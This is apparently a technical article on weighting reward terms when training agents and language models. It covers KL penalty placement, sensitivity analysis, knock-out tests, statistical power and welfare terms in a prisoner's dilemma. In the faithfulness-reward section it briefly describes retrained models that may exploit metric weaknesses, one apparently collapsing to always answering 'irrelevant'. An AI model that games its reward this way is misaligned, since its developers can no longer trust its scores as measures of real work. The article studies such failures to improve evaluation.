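With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen's was unstable at a weight of 1, but the paper is inconsistent about 0.1. A figure caption lists that run as unstable, while the main text counts 0.05 and 0.1 as the stable runs. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training with no penalty, as the derivation predicts.

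The penalty can disrupt training because its gradient is zero only on average. In the yes-or-no example, all five sampled answers are yes about a third of the time, and the average gradient is then 1.25 instead of 0. A larger β amplifies this noise without pulling the model towards the reference model. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise may explain the disruption. It would also fit the odd finding that Llama was stable at a weight of 0.1 but not at 0.05, since a real penalty should get steadily stronger as its weight rises.

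A developer who varied β could therefore see training change and conclude that the penalty was working, when it was only adding noise.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at all four weights. K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, was stable but did worse than K1 in the reward. At a weight of 0.05, K1 in the reward gave Qwen average relative improvements over K3 in the loss of 6.21% on maths and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the relative improvements were 15.94% and 3.65%.

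Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1.875 − 0.489 = 1.386, the same as for the exact divergence. In a shorter test on Qwen with β at 0.1, this combination also did better than K3 in the loss alone.

A penalty with a correct gradient can still be unnecessary. Scores fell as β rose, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the sampled answers come from older versions of the model. Training became unstable without the penalty, but stayed stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

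K1 in the loss didn't help there either. Its average gradient is no longer zero, because the proof that it is zero requires answers sampled from the current model. If an older version that answered yes with probability 0.7 supplied the samples, the average would be 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.625. The term would then push p up from 0.8, further from the older version's 0.7. The reference model still doesn't appear in the calculation, so the term does nothing to keep the model near it.

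Popular training libraries let the user choose both the KL estimator and where to place it. If a paper reports only "a KL penalty with β = 0.1", readers therefore can't tell whether the penalty restrained the model, had no average effect or pushed it the wrong way.

### The KL penalty under GRPO

Shah and colleagues recommend placements with a correct gradient, such as K1 in the reward, as the default. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that this advice doesn't carry over to GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The two papers don't conflict, because Shah and colleagues used training methods without this division.

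If every answer in a GRPO group is correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β, the weight on the penalty, just as it cancelled the weight on execution cost in Alibaba's phone assistant. Yao and colleagues prove that adding the penalty before this division changes GRPO's objective, and they report that training collapsed when they did so.

They also find that when a penalty is placed in the loss, part of its intended effect never reaches the update. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early token affects everything that follows. A penalty in the loss accounts for how far each token's own probability has moved from the reference model's, but not for whether that token leads to text that departs further from the reference later on.

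Yao and colleagues therefore calculate GRPO's advantage from correctness alone. For each token, they then subtract β times the sum of K1 from that token to the end of the answer. In their main large-model test on maths problems, the model solved a larger share of problems at least once in 16 attempts than it did with the usual penalties in the loss.

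## How does sensitivity analysis find a term that does nothing?

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs of a calculation and recording how the output responds. To find terms that have no effect, the analyst changes the weights and records what the agent chooses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from an ablation, which removes a component. In a weighted sum the two overlap, because setting a term's weight to zero removes the term.

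If the agent chooses from a short list of options and the designer knows each option's values, algebra gives the answer exactly.

### Breakpoints

Let h be the weight on the other agent's minutes, and keep the other two weights at 10 and 1. The three plans then score:

- Plan A: 7.0 − 10h
- Plan B: 7.2 − 4h
- Plan C: 5.8

Plan B beats plan C when 7.2 − 4h > 5.8, which means h must be below 1.4/4 = 0.35. It beats plan A by 0.2 + 6h, which is positive for any weight of zero or more. The agent therefore picks B at every weight from 0 up to 0.35. That range includes both zero and the actual weight of 0.1, so the minutes term has no effect on which of these three plans the agent picks.

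The other breakpoints come from the same kind of calculation. If s is the weight on success, plans A, B and C score 0.9s − 3.0, 0.8s − 1.2 and 0.6s − 0.2. Plan B ties with C at s = 5 and with A at s = 18. If c is the weight on cost, the plans score 8.0 − 2c, 7.6 − 0.8c and 6.0 − 0.2c. Plan B then ties with A at c of about 0.333 and with C at about 2.667.

| Weight | Current value | Choice below the interval | Interval where B is best | Choice above it |
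|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | Plan C | 5 to 18 | Plan A |
| Cost | 1 | Plan A | 0.333 to 2.667 | Plan C |
| Minutes | 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.35 | Plan C |

A term is dead if the interval around its current weight reaches down to zero, and here only the minutes interval does.

In general, if option i leads option j by Rᵢ − Rⱼ without term k, and j is better on that term, then j overtakes i when the weight on the term reaches

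w = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where x is an option's value on the term, with penalties counted as negative. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks 85 retired coal sites in the United States by another method, uses a similar formula to find the smallest change in a criterion's weight that would reverse the order of two sites. It expresses that change as a percentage of the weight. It also rules out changes that would take a weight below zero. In the running example, plan C overtakes B if the minutes weight rises by 250%. For plan A to overtake B, the weight would have to fall by 133%, to about −0.033, so the formula excludes that switch.

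The siting study compares all 3,570 pairs of sites to test how stable the whole ranking is. An agent acts only on the top option, so its designer would need just 84 comparisons, one between the top option and each of the others.

These intervals hold only when one weight changes at a time. Plan B remains the best if the designer raises the success weight to 17 or halves the cost weight, but doing both makes plan A the best, by 13.3 to 12.8.

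Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that the weights at which an option is best form a convex set. If B is best at two settings of the weights, it is therefore also best at every setting on the straight line between them. A designer who finds that the agent picks B when the weight on minutes is 0 and when it is 0.3 doesn't have to test 0.1 or 0.2. This shortcut works for an agent that compares its options exactly, but may not work for one that has learned a policy.

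### A sensitive score and an unchanged choice

The agent's best achievable score is the highest of the three plans' scores. As the minutes weight h rises from zero, this score falls as 7.2 − 4h until h reaches 0.35, then stays at 5.8.

Taking the highest of several straight lines at each point gives a convex, piecewise-linear function, made of straight pieces whose slopes increase from left to right. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the same shape for agents that act over many steps. It arises because each policy's weighted return is also a straight line in the weights.

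The slope of each piece is the chosen option's value on the term. At a weight of 0.1, the slope is −4 because plan B takes four minutes. Doubling the weight to 0.2 lowers the agent's score from 6.8 to 6.4, but the agent still picks B.

The slopes for the success and cost weights are 0.8 and −0.8. Someone who ranked the weights by slope would conclude that minutes matter five times as much as cost, even though deleting the cost term changes the plan and deleting the minutes term doesn't. If the designer recorded time in hours, the slope for the time weight would shrink to about −0.07, but the agent's behaviour wouldn't change.

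At a breakpoint, you can make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in behaviour. When the minutes weight passes 0.35, the agent switches from plan B to plan C and its success rate drops from 80% to 60%. Both plans score 5.8 at that weight, so a graph of the best score would bend there but not jump.

Because the slopes never decrease, raising a penalty's weight can't make an exact maximiser choose an option that incurs more of the penalty. If a designer raises the weight on a penalty for taking another agent's time, and the trained agent then takes more of that time, training has missed the optimum, the measurements are noisy, or the program isn't applying the weight as stated.

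### Three tests

Most agents have too many options for anyone to list. Their designers have to run tests instead, and can start with the cheapest.

1. Log each term's weighted value for every option or run, and look at the spread. If it is zero, the term can't affect the choice among those options at any weight. The term is also dead if the spread is smaller than the winner's lead without it. For minutes, the spread is 1.0 and B's lead without the term is only 0.2, so the log doesn't settle the matter.
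2. Knock the term out by setting its weight to zero, and compare the choices. Comparing the scores would be misleading, because removing the minutes term raises the best score from 6.8 to 7.2 without changing the plan.
3. If the choice stays the same, raise the weight well above its normal value. A change in the choice shows that the term was outweighed.

The table applies the tests to the running example, with an added term for a 50-cent licence fee that every plan has to pay.

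| Term | Weighted spread | Choice at zero weight | Choice at ten times the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.0 | Plan C | Plan A | Not dead |
| Cost | 1.8 | Plan A | Plan C | Not dead |
| Minutes | 1.0 | Plan B | Plan C | Outweighed |
| Licence fee | 0 | Plan B | Plan B | Structurally dead |

The raised weight has to be high enough. Tripling the minutes weight to 0.3 changes nothing, so a designer who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the term was structurally dead. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a controller to ride a bicycle, scales each reward weight from 0.1 to 5 times its normal value. That range would include the minutes term's breakpoint, at 3.5 times its normal weight, but would miss a breakpoint at six times.

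With a finite list of options, the designer can work out what happens at very high weights without testing them. As a term's weight rises, the agent eventually picks whichever option does best on that term. If the current winner already does best on it, no increase can change the choice. For example, if plan C weren't available, the minutes term would be structurally dead even though plans A and B differ by six minutes, because B already wins and takes less time. The designer couldn't tell this from a log of the spread alone.

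### Terms that hide each other

Suppose an agent can take an action that gains it 1 point and triggers two penalties of 2 points each. Taking the action scores −3 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. If the designer removes either penalty, the action still scores −1 and the agent still does nothing, so each penalty appears to have no effect. But if the designer removes both, the action scores +1 and the agent takes it.

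Clipping can hide the effect of penalties in a similar way, as in the earlier walking robot example, but here an ordinary weighted sum hides it. A designer who tested each penalty separately and then deleted both as useless would remove the only things preventing the action.

Sometimes one component hides the effect of another, but not the reverse. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested an objective built from rules. One rule favours designs close to a chosen reference point, and another penalises designs that do badly on either of two criteria. Removing the first rule alone barely changed which designs won. Removing the second alone had a large effect on one of the two test problems, where the winning design then followed the reference point almost everywhere because the second rule no longer overrode the first.

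The remedy is a joint knock-out, which removes several terms at once. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since an objective with nine terms has 36 pairs and 511 combinations in all. It is faster to start by removing all the terms that appear to have no effect as a single group. If the choices stay the same, the designer can delete the whole group. If they change, removing smaller groups can show which terms were compensating for each other's removal.

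A test that removes several terms together can't replace tests that remove them one at a time. If an action gets a bonus of 2 from one term and a penalty of 2 from another, removing both terms leaves its score unchanged, but removing only one could change the agent's choice.

In the tool-use project in *What Broke & Why*, training collapsed when all the auxiliary reward terms were removed together. This shows that training depended on at least one of them, but not which one, and the single-term tests weren't all finished.

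### Situations that the tests miss

A term that has no effect in any tested situation may still have one in others. If it changes the choice in a share f of situations, the chance that none of n randomly chosen tests will show its effect is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a term that changes the choice in 1% of situations, that chance is 37% with 100 tests. The designer would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the effect.

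This is a serious problem for penalties on rare harms. Such a penalty is supposed to have no effect in ordinary situations, so a knock-out on ordinary tasks will nearly always make it look useless.

Designers can learn more from fewer tests by constructing situations in which the term should determine the agent's choice. In the running example, they could offer the agent two plans with the same success rate and cost, one taking ten minutes of the other agent's time and one taking none. Any positive weight on minutes should make the agent choose the second plan. If it doesn't, the term isn't working. Passing the test shows only that the term can break a tie, so designers should then make the second plan gradually more expensive. At the stated weights, the agent should stop choosing it once it costs over $1 more than the first.

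### Changing all the weights together

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on simulation, contrasts local sensitivity analysis, which examines a model at one nominal setting, with global analysis, which covers the whole range of each input. A global analysis can find terms that have no effect at the designer's chosen weights but would have one at other reasonable weights.

Suppose the designer keeps the success weight at 10 but considers any cost weight from 0 to 2 and any minutes weight from 0 to 0.2 equally plausible. The agent then picks plan B for 82.6% of the possible weight combinations, plan A for 17.4% and plan C for practically none. Decision analysts call this approach stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) explains that it explores the possible weights and estimates how often each option gets a given rank.

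The minutes term now has an effect at some cost weights. At a weight of 0.5, for instance, the agent picks plan A without the term and plan B with it.

Sobol indices measure such effects by dividing the variance of an output between the inputs. The output here is the choice, recorded as 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that input were known. This index is 46% for the cost weight and 13% for the minutes weight. The remaining 41% comes from their interaction, since the effect of one weight depends on the value of the other.

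An input's total-order index includes its interactions, so the minutes weight has a total of 54%. *sensobol* (2021), which describes software for calculating these indices, notes that analysts use the total-order index to screen out inputs with no influence. A first-order index of zero isn't enough to rule an input out. *Modeling late-time sensitivity to initial conditions in Boussinesq Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2025) points out that such an input has no effect alone but can still contribute to interactions. It also notes that analysts can calculate indices for groups of inputs, much as a joint knock-out tests a group of terms.

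The result also depends on which output the analyst records. If only the minutes weight varies, from 0 to 0.2, it accounts for all the variance in the best score, but the choice doesn't change.

Summary figures can hide large changes for individual options. *PECR* (2026) uses nine weighted components to decide which network vulnerabilities to fix first. It compares the original ranking with those produced by 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. In the broadest test, the median draw kept nine of the original top ten, but one of the ten stayed on the list in only 57.9% of draws.

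### Actual importance and nominal weight

Another global method leaves the weights alone and looks at how the terms vary across the options. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, developed it for composite indices, which are weighted sums that rank countries or universities. Their measure of a component's importance is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

where y is the overall score and E[y | xᵢ] is the average score among options with a given value of component i. The result is the share by which the variance of the score would shrink, on average, if component i were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, it equals the squared correlation between the component and the score.

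Their introductory example is a dean who rates staff by the plain average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7, while the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9, or 77.8%, of the variance in the ratings, and the other two for 11.1% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but that contradicts its own formula, under which the three shares add up to 100%.)

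Rescaling the teaching, administration and publication scores to the same variance doesn't guarantee that they are equally important. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the importance measure is 66% for each of them and 23% for publications.

Paruolo and colleagues found similar mismatches in published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income per person a weight of 33%. Yet fixing any one of the four components would have reduced the index's variance by about 80%, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. They describe the weights in such cases as "little more than cosmetic".

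In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, 2/7. Fixing one would have reduced the index's variance by about two-thirds, and fixing the other by a tenth or less, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated. The two would have needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41 to be equally important by this measure and twice as important as each of the other three components. For the four other indices on which Paruolo and colleagues tried this calculation, no set of positive weights could produce the stated importance.

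The measure is useful for checking whether weights match a designer's priorities, but it is poor at detecting terms that have no effect, because a component can score highly just by being correlated with others. If the dean gave administration a weight of zero, its measured importance would still be 24.5% because it is correlated with teaching.

The squared correlation can also miss a term that decides the outcome. Across the three plans, the correlation between cost and the total score is exactly zero, yet deleting the cost term makes the agent switch from B to A. Paruolo and colleagues warn that the squared correlation can be low for a component that matters, such as when the relationship is U-shaped. But their full measure doesn't help with only three plans. Each plan has a different cost, so the cost alone determines the score and the measure is 100%, as it is for success and minutes.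 The measure describes scores across a whole population of options, whereas an agent's choice depends only on which option ranks first.

### Options that no weights select

A balanced option can lose under a weighted sum at every weight, so a weight sweep will never show it as the winner, however fine the steps. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with a weight of w on the first term and 1 − w on the second. The balanced option always totals 0.4, while the better of the other two always totals at least 0.5.

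*ParetoChat* (2026) calls such an option unsupported, meaning that it is Pareto optimal but no weighted sum selects it. If the compromise scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, the agent would choose it at weights between 0.45 and 0.55.

As w rises from 0 to 1, the agent picks (0, 1) until w reaches 0.5 and then switches to (1, 0). A designer who tried only weights from 0.1 to 0.4 would see no change and might think the terms had no effect. Someone who tried the whole range might conclude that no compromise existed.

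Frommann shows that a sweep through weights can miss almost all of the Pareto optimal designs. One of the test problems has 10,001 designs along a curve, all of them Pareto optimal. A sweep through 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, selected only the two designs at the ends.

The options that a weighted sum misses may be the ones people want. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. No weighted sum of the two quantities would select the mixed site, but the owner may prefer it because the company could then serve clients who want different minerals.

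Randomising can sometimes help. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both terms. This is enough if only the long-run average matters, but each run still ends at one of the extremes. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, cite a theorem that in convex problems every Pareto-optimal solution is best for some set of weights. They warn that weighted sums may work poorly in non-convex problems, such as planning a route through a list of cities.

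A designer can also replace the weighted sum with a Tchebycheff objective. This measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point on each term and multiplies each shortfall by the term's weight. The agent then chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (1, 1), the compromise falls short by 0.6 on both terms, and each of the other options falls short by 1 on one term. The agent therefore chooses the compromise at any weight between 0.375 and 0.625. In Frommann's test, an objective of this kind reached almost the entire curve.

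This objective can also make terms have no effect, because only the largest weighted shortfall counts. With equal weights, improving the compromise from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.9) would leave its score unchanged. Frommann's version adds a thousandth of the weighted sum of the shortfalls, so such improvements still change the score slightly.

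## What have ablations and weight sweeps found in trained agents?

In the three-plan example, a designer can set a weight to zero, recalculate the scores and see at once whether the choice changes. To test a term in a trained agent, the designer has to train a second agent without it and compare the two. This can take days, and two agents trained on the same objective may differ by chance.

### Five terms for tool use

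Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained language models to handle requests by calling software tools, such as ones that transfer money or move files. Their reward was a weighted sum:

R = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × names + 0.1 × arguments

Validity measures whether the calls are well formed and run without errors. Coverage is the share of required steps that the model completes in the right order. Efficiency is a penalty for unnecessary calls, so it is never above zero. The last two terms measure how many calls use a tool from the reference solution and how many of the values passed to tools match those in that solution.

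To find out what each term contributed, they retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with one term removed at a time. They also tried a stricter efficiency penalty. The table gives the scores with the full reward and the change in points for each variant.

| Reward | Weight of the changed term | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | – | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
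| Without validity | 0.5 | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| Without coverage | 0.5 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Without efficiency | 0.15 | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Without names | 0.2 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Without arguments | 0.1 | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Stricter efficiency penalty | 0.15 | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of tool calls, τ²-bench tests conversations with a simulated customer, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning. Each of the five ablations lowered at least two of the three scores, and three of them also raised the third. Removing the validity term raised the τ²-bench score but lowered the other two, so testing on τ²-bench alone would have suggested that the model was better without that term.

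The weights are a poor guide to these effects. Removing the names term, with a weight of 0.2, did more damage than removing coverage, with a weight of 0.5, possibly because the two terms overlap. A call counts towards coverage only if it uses the right tool, so the names term still rewards part of the same behaviour when coverage is removed.

The normal efficiency penalty allows 1.5 times as many calls as the reference solution, so a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. The stricter version allows only four. Under the stricter version, a model that makes six calls loses 0.15 × 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.0375 points, out of a maximum total of 1.3. This small change hurt performance on BFCL more than removing the penalty did. The models were trained with GRPO, which can magnify such differences when a group's answers are otherwise equally good.

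Abdelaziz and colleagues found that deleting the names term lowered scores by 9.2 points across the three benchmarks, compared with 6.5 for the validity term and 5.7 for the efficiency penalty. They conclude that the names term and the efficiency penalty matter most because removing either lowers scores by about nine points, but the 9.3-point drop for efficiency came from making the penalty stricter.

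Some of these differences may be due to chance. The results give one score per variant, with no error bars. In another experiment, the team kept the reward the same and changed only the language model that generated the training conversations. The Qwen model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, more than in any of the five knock-outs. The team describes that experiment's results as within noise, so a knock-out's drop of 6.0 points could be noise too. Training several models on the full reward with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary when nothing has been removed.

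### Bonus, distance and effort in a simulated arm

A much larger study comes from research on how people use devices. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, released 517 trained policies, most of which control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The reward at each time step was

r = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

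The bonus is 1 when the arm achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. Distance measures how far the fingertip is from the target, and effort penalises strenuous or jerky movements. The study tested several formulas for distance and effort, and trained agents more than once under many of the reward settings, up to seven times in one task.

In that task, the arm has four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. When either the distance term or the bonus was missing, it succeeded less than 25% of the time. With both, it nearly always succeeded, even without an effort term.

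With no effort term, every tested bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100%. Larger weights only slowed training, which took 12 million steps to converge at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. At weights of 0.25 and 0, the arm usually approached the right button but failed to press it. A designer who saw only the results for weights of 0.5 and above might wrongly conclude that the bonus had no effect.

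The same bonus mattered much less when the arm had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus at every time step its fingertip was inside the target. Agents with a distance term did about as well without the bonus, and an agent trained on the bonus alone also followed the target accurately. Either term was enough on its own, so removing one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

At a bonus weight of 8, the fingertip spent less time inside the target than at lower weights, even though the bonus rewards that time. An agent that exactly maximised its objective wouldn't do this, so the result suggests a failure of training, unless discounting explains it.

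The success rate also didn't measure much of what the effort term was meant to improve. Without that term, or with a low weight on it, some arms hit the red button with the back of the hand or the base of the finger, often after several attempts, but each eventual press still counted as a success. Selder and colleagues noticed the problem by watching videos, and found that a higher effort weight could remove it. For three of the four effort formulas, weights above 10 left the arm unable to do the task or able to press only the nearest button.

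They advise starting without an effort term and adding one if the movement becomes unstable. This makes sense for a designer who mainly wants the arm to succeed, but one who wants it to move like a person's arm has to measure that separately, because an arm with a 100% success rate can still move very oddly.

### A faithfulness reward that seemed to lower scores

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, faced a similar problem with language models. They trained a small Llama model to analyse scientific arguments, for example by finding claims in grant proposals and drafting replies to peer reviewers. The reward combined four terms:

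- correct answers
- faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning is consistent and supports the answer
- attribution, meaning that the reasoning draws on the source text
- correct formatting

They then retrained the model with each term removed in turn and compared 17 scores across seven tasks. Removing the reward for correct answers lowered 16 of the scores, while removing the faithfulness reward raised 13, including accuracy at detecting claims, which went from 84.75% to 99%.

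At least one of the improvements is misleading. In the evidence-detection task, the model decides whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and about 98% of the examples are irrelevant. Removing the faithfulness reward raised accuracy from 71% to 99.5%, but the F1 score, which drops when a model misses the rarer categories, fell from 43.23 to 33.25.

Suppose a model always answers "irrelevant" and is right 99.5% of the time. Its F1 score is about 0.9975 for that category and 0 for the other two, which averages to 33.25%. This matches the reported score exactly, so the retrained model had probably stopped looking for evidence.

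The missing faithfulness reward may not have caused this collapse. The model trained without the attribution reward got exactly the same two scores. So did another model in the paper, which was trained by reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning and apparently received the full reward. Some training runs could therefore collapse whichever reward terms are present.

For claim detection, accuracy and F1 both rose without the faithfulness reward, so the same explanation doesn't obviously apply. The term may reduce performance on that task.

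Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the faithfulness reward anyway. They suspect that models trained without it exploit weaknesses in the metrics, and they cite earlier work to argue that the reward reduces logical errors. This is reasonable, but their knock-out can't confirm it because none of the 17 scores measures whether the reasoning supports the answer. A better test would use a judge that played no part in training to check the reasoning of models trained with and without the reward.

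The knock-out of the attribution term has a different weakness, because it leaves another incentive to use the source in place. The program multiplies the weighted sum by a factor that shrinks when the reasoning is short or makes little use of the source text.

### What 100 questions can't show

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A knock-out with low power will usually show no significant change, whether or not the term matters.

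Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, tested a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers. The method has four components, for correctness, efficiency, reflection and diverse tool use. On 100 reasoning questions, the full version scored 73%, as did the version with only the correctness component. Removing efficiency gave 75%, and removing either reflection or diverse tool use gave 71%.

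The full version's score, based on 100 questions, had a 95% confidence interval of 63.6% to 80.7%. All the other scores fell within that interval, and Yu and colleagues conclude that no component is individually essential. But by this rule, a version that scored 64% would also have counted as unchanged, despite getting nine more questions wrong than the full version.

Suppose removing a component really lowers accuracy from 73% to 68%. If each version answers its own set of 100 questions, a standard test at the 5% significance level detects the drop only about 12% of the time. It would detect a ten-point drop about 33% of the time. Detecting the five-point drop 80% of the time would take about 1,300 questions per version.

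Since every version answered the same 100 questions, a paired test could be more informative. It uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If removing a component made the model fail six questions and fix none, the drop would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. If it made the model fail 16 and fix ten, the net drop would also be six points, but the p-value would be about 0.33. The published totals don't distinguish these cases.

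Showing that a component has no effect is harder than failing to find one. The designer has to decide how small a drop is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the two versions are tested on separate sets of questions, ruling out a three-point drop would take about 1,700 questions per version, even if both scored the same.

Adding more test questions also doesn't remove every source of error. In a later session with the same model and the same 100 questions, a single attempt without revision scored 81%, about seven points higher than before. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap, which is larger than any difference in their knock-out, to variation between sessions. For retrained agents, chance differences between training runs add uncertainty that an interval based only on the number of test questions leaves out.

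Smaller tests are even less reliable. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) mentions a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. With 36 samples, the 95% confidence interval for a score near 50% is about 16 points either way.

### Re-scoring, changing the prompt and retraining

Yu and colleagues wrote their four components as a weighted reward, but they never calculated it or used it to train a model. They removed a component by changing the instructions in the prompt while the model's parameters stayed fixed, so their result is about how the model responds to those instructions. A model that ignores an instruction to reflect on its reasoning might still learn to reflect if training rewarded it.

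The questions also involved no tools, so the component for diverse tool use could not have any effect. It could still matter for an agent that searches the web, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge by leaving that test to future work.

Re-scoring saved runs is another alternative to retraining that takes little compute. The designer recalculates each run's total without a term and checks whether the ranking changes. This is enough for an agent that picks from a fixed list, as in the three-plan example. But if the agent was trained, the full objective shaped its saved runs, so they may contain few examples of the behaviour that the term discouraged.

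Removing a term from the logged scores can understate its effect on training. In the tool-use study, the efficiency penalty shrank towards zero as the models learned to make fewer unnecessary calls, so removing it from the logged scores near the end of training would have changed little. But the model trained without the penalty from the start scored four points lower on BFCL. If that drop is real, the penalty had shaped the agent's behaviour before it almost disappeared from the logs.

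### When the test itself changes the output

A knock-out can also show an effect when the term does nothing. The clearest example comes from psychology, where researchers sometimes delete information from a model's input to learn what people base their choices on. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested this method on simulated people whose decision rules were known.

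Each simulated person repeatedly chose among four options with changing rewards. The rule for choosing gave weight w to the rewards learned so far and 1 − w to a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. Xie trained several kinds of model to predict the next choice from earlier choices and rewards, then altered the rewards in the models' input.

When w was zero, rewards had no influence on the choices. Yet deleting rewards from a Transformer's input raised its prediction error by 0.257 nats per choice, which means the probability it gave to the actual choice fell by about 23% on (geometric) average. When w was 1 and the rule gave past choices no weight of their own, the same deletion raised the error by only 0.220 nats. Judged by this test, rewards would seem to matter slightly more when they had no influence on the choices.

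Deleting the rewards also shifts everything after them to a new position in the input. The Transformer was never trained on sequences like this, which probably explains why it did worse.

The opposite error also occurred when Xie replaced each person's rewards with someone else's and left the choices unchanged. At w = 1, this raised the true decision rule's prediction error by 2.067 nats but the Transformer's by only 0.084. People tend to return to options that gave high rewards, so past choices carry information about past rewards, and a model can predict well while relying little on the rewards themselves. The Transformer's small increase is therefore weak evidence of how much the people relied on rewards.

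These models predict choices and were not trained to earn a weighted reward, but a similar problem can affect tests on agents. For example, some agents take their reward weights as an input, and setting one to zero may disrupt the behaviour of an agent that rarely received a zero in training. A useful control is to make a similar change that should have no effect and measure how much the behaviour changes.

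When an ablation retrains the agent, the control is another training run on the full reward with a different random seed. Noise can also make a weight sweep look meaningful, as with the KL penalty that had no average effect but disrupted training at some weights.

### Reading a flat sweep

A sweep that shows no change in behaviour has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up test.

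| Explanation | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Any weight in the range is enough | Bonus weights from 0.5 to 100 in the button task | Behaviour changes when the weight is zero |
| The term is structurally dead | A reward for diverse tool use in tasks without tools | Behaviour stays the same at zero and at very high weights |
| The range is too narrow | Length weights between 0.5 and 1 in the GDPO experiment | Behaviour changes at more extreme weights |
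| The outcome measure misses the term's purpose | Success rate as a test of the effort term | A direct measure of that purpose changes |
| The test has too little power | Scores based on 100 questions | A difference appears with more questions or training runs |

Measuring what the term was meant to change usually takes less compute than any other follow-up, because it needs no new training. If the agents in the sweep were saved, the designer can run them again and check, for example, how smoothly a robot arm moves or whether a model's reasoning supports its answer.

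The next step is to repeat the knock-out and raised-weight tests from the three plans, training a new agent for each test. A change in behaviour counts as an effect only if it is larger than the differences between repeat training runs with the full objective.

If neither test changes anything, the designer still has to check whether another term is substituting for the one tested. In the target-following task, the distance term substituted for the bonus.

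## When does a term for other agents' welfare change what an agent does?

In the three-plan example, the term for the other agent's minutes starts to change the choice at a weight of 0.35. That agent loses time but makes no choices of its own. When the other agents also make choices, the effect of a welfare term depends on those choices as well as on the term's weight.

The simplest objective of this kind adds a weighted version of the other agent's payoff:

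U = own payoff + w × other agent's payoff

At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 a dollar counts the same whoever gets it.

### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives the agent's own payoff, then the other agent's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

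For a selfish agent, defection is dominant, meaning that it is the best reply to either move. Two selfish agents therefore get 1 each, although both could have had 3. With the welfare term, the agent's scores become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating scores higher when w is above 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating scores higher when w is above 1/4. The weight therefore has three ranges:

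- Below 1/4, defection is still dominant and the welfare term is dead.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply is the opposite of the other agent's move.
- Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant.

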